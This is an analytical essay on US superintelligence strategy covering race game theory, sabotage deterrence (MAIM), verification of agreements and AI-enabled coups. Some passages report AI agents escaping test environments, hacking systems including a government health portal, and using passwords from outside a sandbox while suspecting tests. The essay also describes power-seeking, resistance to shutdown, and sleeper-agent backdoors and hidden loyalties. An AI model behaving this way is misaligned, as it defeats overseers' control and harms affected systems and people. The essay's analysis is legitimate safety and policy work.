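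The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to computer networks and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use research, and risks from models that escape control. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

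The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so US policy in late 2026 is voluntary coordination. Companies still face pressure to cooperate, because one that annoys the administration may lose government contracts or receive another export order like Anthropic's, and Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises. The 120-day review could still lead to binding rules. On 1 December Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, wrote about what the Force had "a chance" to do, in an article listed as RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

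Aschenbrenner expected a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts and found the political ones mostly unfulfilled or reversed, while those about computing and energy had held up better. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner predicted. But he expected the government to act late and suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when it went from playing down COVID-19 to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The lack of a project in December 2026 is therefore only mild evidence against his forecast.

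### How well the Manhattan Project fits

A national AI effort would differ from the Manhattan Project in nearly every feature that made the wartime project suitable for state control, although Aschenbrenner, the commission and Wright all compare the two.

| | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion in total, from the government | Far more, mostly from private investors |
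| Staff | About 130,000 at its peak | Thousands at each leading company |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | Companies advertise their models and sell access |
| Goal | A working atomic bomb | Many products, with no agreed finishing line |
| Customer | The US government | Consumers, companies and governments in many countries |

An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project no longer needs state funding. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product, which would be about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture by OpenAI and its partners. But Aschenbrenner argues that a single training cluster might cost a trillion dollars by 2030, about as much as the United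 States spends on defence in a year. If he is right, private investors might want government money or guarantees before risking that much.

Most of the Manhattan Project's staff built and ran the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and few of them knew what the material was for. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would be much easier to vet, but each member would know far more. One traitor can also do great damage in a large project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy.

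The secrecy of the Manhattan Project helped reveal it to the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If the leading AI companies withdrew their best models from sale and sent their researchers to a guarded site, China could notice with little or no spying.

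Building the atomic bomb was also a single task with a clear test of success. On 16 July 1945 the first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert, and everyone present knew it worked. A superintelligence project might have no such test, so its managers would have to decide repeatedly whether a model was capable enough to use and whether they understood it well enough to train the next one.

The difference in customers weakens the case for state ownership most. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that governments would fight to control AGI if it were a single oracle and army that could do any task on command. If AGI is instead a general input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and data, the state can protect its military uses without controlling the rest. The Air Force, for example, keeps its aircraft designs secret without owning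 the electricity industry. Aschenbrenner himself expects companies to sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period is over. The disagreement is about that period and depends on whether the same model that writes a company's software could also design a weapon or break into a military network. Models of 2026 already combine some of these abilities, so the state can't leave civilian models entirely alone.

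Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Their decisions could also eventually harm millions of people, and Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving individuals so much responsibility. But it is misleading about how the harm occurs, because a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from a publicly released model comes later, from what users do with it. Gibbons wants policymakers to give the government time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

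Her comparison also poses a problem for Aschenbrenner. He objects to a chief executive having power like that of the nuclear button, but he would move that power to a chain of command that ends with one person. Gibbons notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. A superintelligence project could adopt similar rules, for instance by requiring several officials from different branches of government to agree before it uses a new system for military purposes.

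### One project or several

A joint programme would probably merge the leading laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the distribution of power. It concludes that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but that this is very uncertain.

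A single project would largely end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. This benefit is smaller if regulation could also slow several separate companies down. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

A US-led project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. If five equally equipped American laboratories pooled their chips, the project could give one training run up to five times the compute that any one of them could alone. A fivefold increase is equivalent to about 11 months of algorithmic progress at the current pace. A larger lead would give the United States more time to pause for safety work. But China could merge its own laboratories, and might do so faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of rival teams trying different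 ideas might also slow the American project.

Forethought adds that a president who founded a project to beat China might find it politically harder to stop for safety checks, even with a comfortable lead. This is a serious problem for premise 6, because a longer lead makes the transition safer only if whoever holds it is willing to use some of it on safety.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. If each of five laboratories had a 10% chance of losing its weights to China in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be safer, but it would also be a more attractive target, so China would try harder and probably start sooner. The merger would make theft less likely only if China's extra effort left the project's risk below 41%. Forethought therefore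 expects centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. It also thinks the government could protect several companies well, or require them to protect themselves.

Companies that compete for customers have a reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply. A single project would not have that reason, so people outside it might have to use much weaker AI. Officials could require the project to license its models to many companies, and could limit its right to lobby or own media. Forethought objects that officials could later drop these rules, whereas companies have to keep selling to survive. Merging the companies into one project would also remove the independent experts best placed to expose misconduct, and could make a coup easier.

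*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading frontier AI more widely, by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would greatly reduce the concentration of power, but it would also give up the American lead, so the plan makes sense only if other states, including China, accept the delay too.

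### Keeping the options open

A 2026 RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), avoids committing the United States to any of these plans yet. It aims to secure an American advantage while making sure that humanity survives with some control over its future. RAND describes seven possible strategies. In Dominance, the United States leads development and suppresses everyone else's. Others include joint development with China, a verified global halt, and Acceleration, which leaves safety to markets and rapid trial and error. RAND's most extreme option is a set of remote, self-sustaining settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

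The right choice depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer with confidence.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people coexist with advanced AI? | Building and deploying it makes more sense | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can states agree on restraint? | They can cooperate | Only coercion could enforce restraint |
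| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | The United States might sensibly act alone | Nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
| Can controls suppress other AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press on while the United States holds back |

A US project aimed at dominance needs favourable answers to several of these questions, and the evidence on two of them is mixed at best. A rival's surviving nuclear weapons would probably keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage unless AI progress were extremely fast, and four years of chip controls have left China only months behind.

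RAND would therefore fund preparations that suit many outcomes, including safety research, tools for tracking compute at home and abroad, ways to verify an international agreement, and emergency plans. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller likewise put avoiding disaster and preserving long-term choices ahead of winning the race. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current US policy is mostly RAND's Acceleration strategy, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

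The value of waiting depends on how long the government would have to act afterwards. Suppose a single project is equally likely to turn out well, worth 10 points, or badly, worth minus 10. Founding it today is worth nothing on average. If the government could learn the outcome by waiting a year, and the delay cut the benefit of a good project from 10 points to 8, waiting would be worth 4 points on average, because the government would found the project only if it would turn out well. But if an intelligence explosion began during that year and the project came too late to matter, waiting would be worth nothing. Aschenbrenner fears this second case. Segal warns instead that a government that oversteps in its dealings with the laboratories would slow innovation and damage international trust in American technology.

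Some preparations can't wait because they take years, such as building a data centre that can resist a determined Chinese operation and assembling a government team able to judge a frontier model without relying on its developer. The United States would need both for a state-owned programme, a joint one or strict rules on private laboratories, so it can start on them before it chooses.

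## How rival states would respond: racing, sabotage and agreement

Premise 6 is that a US lead makes the transition to superintelligence safer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could give up part of a "healthy lead", for example to spend extra months on alignment during an intelligence explosion, and still finish first. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

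This argument assumes that the United States will have a lead. But other governments will notice it trying to get one, and they can respond by racing, stealing, attacking or offering a deal. Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm too. Premise 6 holds only if rivals' responses leave the United States with enough lead time for safety work.

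### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found little public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that the story of a race comes mostly from the American side, and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from competitive policies. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

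Some evidence, however, suggests that China would race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to calls for a ban on superintelligence. It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. NIPP, an American think tank on defence policy, argues that China is behind in both models and chips, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If so, Chinese support for international limits would be weak evidence of restraint.

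Although a company's roadmap is not a national programme, most of the American effort is also corporate, so China could be racing without a visible state project. The evidence best fits CNAS's judgement that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not its guiding goal. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, so a US crash programme could create the competitor it was meant to beat. If China is not racing, the United States can already give up some of its lead to work on safety.

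### The race as a game

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one of them.

| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if a lone winner safely dominates | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if a lone winner may also lose control | 3 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does. So both states race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think the race is inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

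If the risk of losing control lowers that 5 to 3, a state's best choice depends on the chance *p* that its rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It illustrates this with payoffs to a state of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors would miss some violations.

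However, leaders would have to agree about the danger. Suppose a safe win is worth 5 and losing control is worth −15. A 10% chance of losing control lowers the value of racing alone to 3, but a 1% chance lowers it only to 4.8, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one when the risk exceeds 5%, and experts' estimates range from far below that level to far above it.

Fear of a rival can also outweigh a serious fear of the technology. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

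### The Manhattan Trap

The trap in Katzke and Futerman's title comes from assuming that the dominance argument is correct. If superintelligence would give its first holder power over nuclear-armed states, and China's leaders understood this, they would see a US project as a threat to their survival. Hopes of an "eternal 1991" would not reassure them. China could then steal the project's research, which would eliminate the US lead. If American security prevented the theft, China might attack the data centres before the project finished.

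Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US project. China might fail to realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race for the United States to win. The United States might hide its progress, but construction, power use, chip orders and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. On this account, a comfortable American lead would itself provoke an attack.

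A rival may see the danger and still not attack. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but let China build the bomb. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the result of a war game depends heavily on what its players and designers believe. Their argument also has less force against people who want only a modest technological lead, since China would have less reason to go to war over that.

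### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a lead can make a race safer. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

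Suppose each team knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of just under *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* is no more than 0.3 ÷ *e*. More generally, up to the maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

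With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.6. This supports premise 6 but sets a condition on it, because chip controls and talk of dominance would not improve safety if they increased enmity as fast as they increased the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's skill. With two teams, full enmity, and a range of skill as wide as the range of safety, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that discovers a competitor just behind it cuts corners on safety. Inspections that showed two governments how close they were could therefore increase the risk if the governments then failed to agree on limits.

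Roussel and colleagues extend this model by letting the cost of losing control exceed the value of winning. A state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause for safety, which slows it down but removes the risk. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part. In the right-hand column, one state's lead is a third larger than the ground it would lose by pausing.

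| Cost of losing control (a safe win = 1) | Equal rivals | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear lead helps most when both governments greatly fear losing control, because they then pause even if they don't trust each other. At moderate levels of fear, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, while the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% with both racing to about 6%. Pausing therefore makes everyone safer but makes the leader much more likely to come second, which supporters of dominance say would be intolerable.

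Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence comes mostly from before 2026, and Rendall and colleagues found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about alignment. In both models, a state that is behind can only race or hold back, not attack.

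### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of a race. The simplest is that the United States might lose it. China builds power stations and factories faster, and if a US programme provoked it into a serious effort, the United States might have been safer not starting a race. An essay in Lawfare argues that being first may not matter so much, since weapons developed in one country have always spread to others able to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy. If that is right, losing would be less disastrous, though winning would also be less valuable.

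War is another danger. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to measure AI capability, so two states could enter a crisis each believing it was stronger. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger because China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that either power would start a war just to stop the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state over computer research would be extremely risky, whether or not that research could ever defeat the attacker's deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres might seem as threatening.

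The last danger, which has no precedent in earlier arms races, is that people might lose control of the AI itself. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, but they can't see directly whether a model has learned the goal they intended or another goal that earns the same reward. Many researchers expect a very capable system to seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its goal, because both would help it succeed. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

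OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems in 2026, Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on one such case, the hacking of Hugging Face, as evidence that models knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September.

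These incidents show that developers can't yet contain their agents reliably, but not that an AI tried to take power, and the prime minister called the direct effects of the Australian breach minor. There has also been progress in tests where Anthropic ran its models in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This somewhat supports premise 6, because it suggests that extra months of work can make models safer. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour outside a test is harder to predict.

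A lead of months may provide much less safety when AI is improving far faster than it is now. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, and that a method for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a vastly more capable successor. Developers would then have to invent new methods within weeks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, step by step

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would work as follows.

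1. A state begins an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person.
2. Rival intelligence agencies find out, by spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
3. Rival governments conclude that they lose either way. If the state controls its superintelligence, it can dominate them. If it loses control, the AI may kill everyone.
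4. They sabotage the project, starting with covert methods such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. If these don't work, they attack the cooling or power systems openly with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Because every state expects this treatment, none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence. The standoff gives them time to negotiate inspections and safer ways to proceed.

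Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states are already close to this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also want each side to tell the other what would provoke an attack, and to put its largest data centres far from cities.

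If MAIM works, the plan in premise 6 fails, because rivals would disable the American project before it got far enough ahead to use its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a US Manhattan Project, which they describe as a desert compound that satellites would easily spot.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

It is harder to tell when to sabotage a rival's AI project than when to respond to a nuclear attack, because research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small for any one to justify an attack. By August 2026 OpenAI was already running about three agent-workdays for every human workday, and there is no obvious ratio at which recursive self-improvement begins. David Abecassis adds, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that developers themselves often can't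 predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign spy has little chance of predicting it. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a deterrent threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everybody notices a blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja respond better to the worry that a recursion might finish within days, before anyone could react. They argue that most projections put it at months to years, and that talks between governments could establish earlier warning signs.

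Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers keep backups of their models and can resume training after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. If finishing superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the attempt costs 20, the government will give up only if it expects sabotage to succeed more than 80% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related argument by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

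Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is still useful even if it only slows a racer down. Protecting a project takes money and time away from research, and a state that fortifies its data centres while refusing to talk reveals its intentions. This is plausible, but it turns MAIM from a standoff into a slower race with regular attacks, any of which could escalate.

Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. China might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and if Washington expected this, it would ignore China's threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that clear rules would at least reduce them. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran,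 unlike China and the United States, has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. Resilience makes a sudden attack less tempting, as hidden submarines do, but it also removes the rival's means of stopping a bid for dominance. Whether to protect data centres or leave them exposed depends on whether a surprise attack or an unstoppable project is the greater danger.

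### Whether states could agree to hold back

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals would fail because "breakout" is too easy, meaning that a state could suddenly abandon the agreement, start an intelligence explosion and win before anyone caught up. He argues that nuclear arms control was more stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a rival gained little by secretly building a few hundred more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, which would be unstable because the first state to cheat could dominate the rest.

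Katzke and Futerman would answer that a state has little reason to break out of an agreement if it expects war or loss of control to follow. This argument holds for governments that share their view of the danger, but Aschenbrenner is probably right about a government that considers the risk small.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and weaker states, which Hendrycks and colleagues also propose. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals while other members promised not to build any, so it is weaker evidence that the United States and China could restrain themselves. A state that broke an AI agreement might also leave others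 less time to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, which left years for diplomacy, while an intelligence explosion might leave months.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without learning secrets that would help their own side in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this is easiest when a military technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and is not spread throughout the economy. Missile defences met both conditions, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited them for thirty years. Biological weapons work is hard to tell apart from civilian research because the same laboratory can make vaccines or pathogens, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing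 the convention that banned them.

Superintelligence probably falls between these cases. Katzke and Futerman think satellites could spot a project to build it, because it would need the world's largest data centres. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers and auditors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location by timing signals from known landmarks, and AI inspectors that examine a data centre's code and reveal only whether it complies. But the same data centre can train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next. NIPP goes further, arguing that governments can't count and cap AI as they do weapons, because it is a general-purpose capability.

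Better algorithms will make it harder every year to verify an agreement by monitoring compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a training run that takes 33,000 H100 chips now would take about 150 in three years, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The first superintelligence may need far more compute than today's models, so the largest data centres could still be worth monitoring. But limits on compute alone would work only for a time. Abecassis would impose limits early, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

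The two governments are far from such an agreement. Their statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers only one use of AI, and the dialogue they began in September 2026 has not even settled their dispute over chip sales. Sharing safety research would be easier, since neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

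### The laboratories' proposals to slow down

American companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, briefly interrupting the cycle in which AI speeds up AI research.

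The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors are free to carry on. The estimate doesn't include what Anthropic's safety researchers might achieve during the delay, which could be worth more than the postponement.

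OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a collective approach the same day. Under the proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

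A shared limit would address the main weakness of a delay by one company, because its competitors would have to stop too. But the proposal is voluntary, so it would bind Chinese developers only if they joined. The best Chinese models are roughly six months behind, so if every American laboratory halted for six weeks while China carried on at full speed, the American lead would shrink by about a quarter.

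## Whether the government in control would be safe

Premise 7 is that the US government would be a trustworthy holder of superintelligence. Supporters of a US-led project rarely defend this premise at length. Most seem to rely on a short inference:

1. The United States is a democracy.
2. Democracies restrain their rulers.
3. So the US government would use superintelligence with restraint.

The conclusion that the government in control would be safe assumes that whatever restrains rulers today would still restrain a ruler who commanded a superintelligence. Voters can punish a president who mistreats Americans, but that restraint may not protect foreigners, who have no vote.

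### How democracies restrain their rulers

The first step is true, although American democracy has weakened. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, cut the country's score from 94 out of 100 in 2010 to 83 in 2020, compared with 9 for China.

American institutions restrain presidents, but sometimes late. In 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, into camps, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order that removed them from their homes. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this, but only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the programme to newspapers.

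Courts and legislatures have no armies, so they can restrain a ruler only if the soldiers and officials who would carry out an illegal order can refuse it or report it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and the special forces commander later said he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers from the chamber. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

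Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply and keep quiet is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real people under the same pressure often comply together, so needing many helpers is a weaker safeguard than this calculation suggests, but a ruler who needs fewer helpers is still harder to stop.

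Rulers also need taxpayers. Income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages, provide about 85% of US federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax data centres and robot factories instead, and it would lose little revenue in a general strike. Governments that live on oil revenue often have less reason to bargain with their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, however, so strong institutions may survive a change in who pays for the state. But Norway's rulers still needed human police officers and soldiers, and a government with advanced AI might not.

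### Three ways AI could enable a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Each replacement might be legal and seem like a sensible way to save money. Nobody would have to intend a coup at the start, because an AI army that engineers built to obey the chain of command would obey the president.

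AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone who controlled their training could produce military robots that passed every security test and later turned on the government. Once AI systems do AI research, a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that simple hidden behaviour can already be trained into a model. Their model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

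The third way is exclusive access, where a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack opponents, persuade the public or design weapons. A president might use such a system to find compromising material on hostile legislators and prepare legal pretexts for ignoring a court. This doesn't require robots, so it could happen sooner than a takeover by a robot army.

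Some features of the United States would slow a coup. The states run elections and have their own police, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. These obstacles are probably strong against the AI of 2026, but they would be weaker if premises 1 and 2 are true, because the holder of superintelligence could then overcome far better defended opponents abroad.

### Aschenbrenner's dictator

Aschenbrenner supports the US-led project, but his Situational Awareness contains the best-known description of a permanent AI dictatorship. In it, AI systems assess every citizen for dissent, lie detectors almost never fail, and a robot army and police force obey one leader perfectly. Such a regime could prevent the coups, revolts and defeats that ended past dictatorships, and so keep power permanently.

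Aschenbrenner offers this as a reason to keep superintelligence from the Chinese Communist Party, but an American president with the same obedient forces would have the same power. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

Aschenbrenner writes that anyone will find it hard to resist using the power of superintelligence, and hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". He favours democracy without claiming that American values are correct. Because nobody knows which values are right, he argues, a society needs ways to experiment, compete and correct its errors.

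This is an attractive defence of democracy, but it gives premise 7 little support. The US Constitution divides power because its framers did not count on wise rulers. James Madison warned in 1787 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". The division works because the people in each branch can obstruct the others, and an obedient AI workforce would make obstruction harder. A decisive strategic advantage would also end much of the competition between states, which Aschenbrenner wants to preserve as one way of correcting errors.

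### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical evidence for American restraint comes from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had an atomic bomb. The United States did not try to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, partly for reasons of conscience. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

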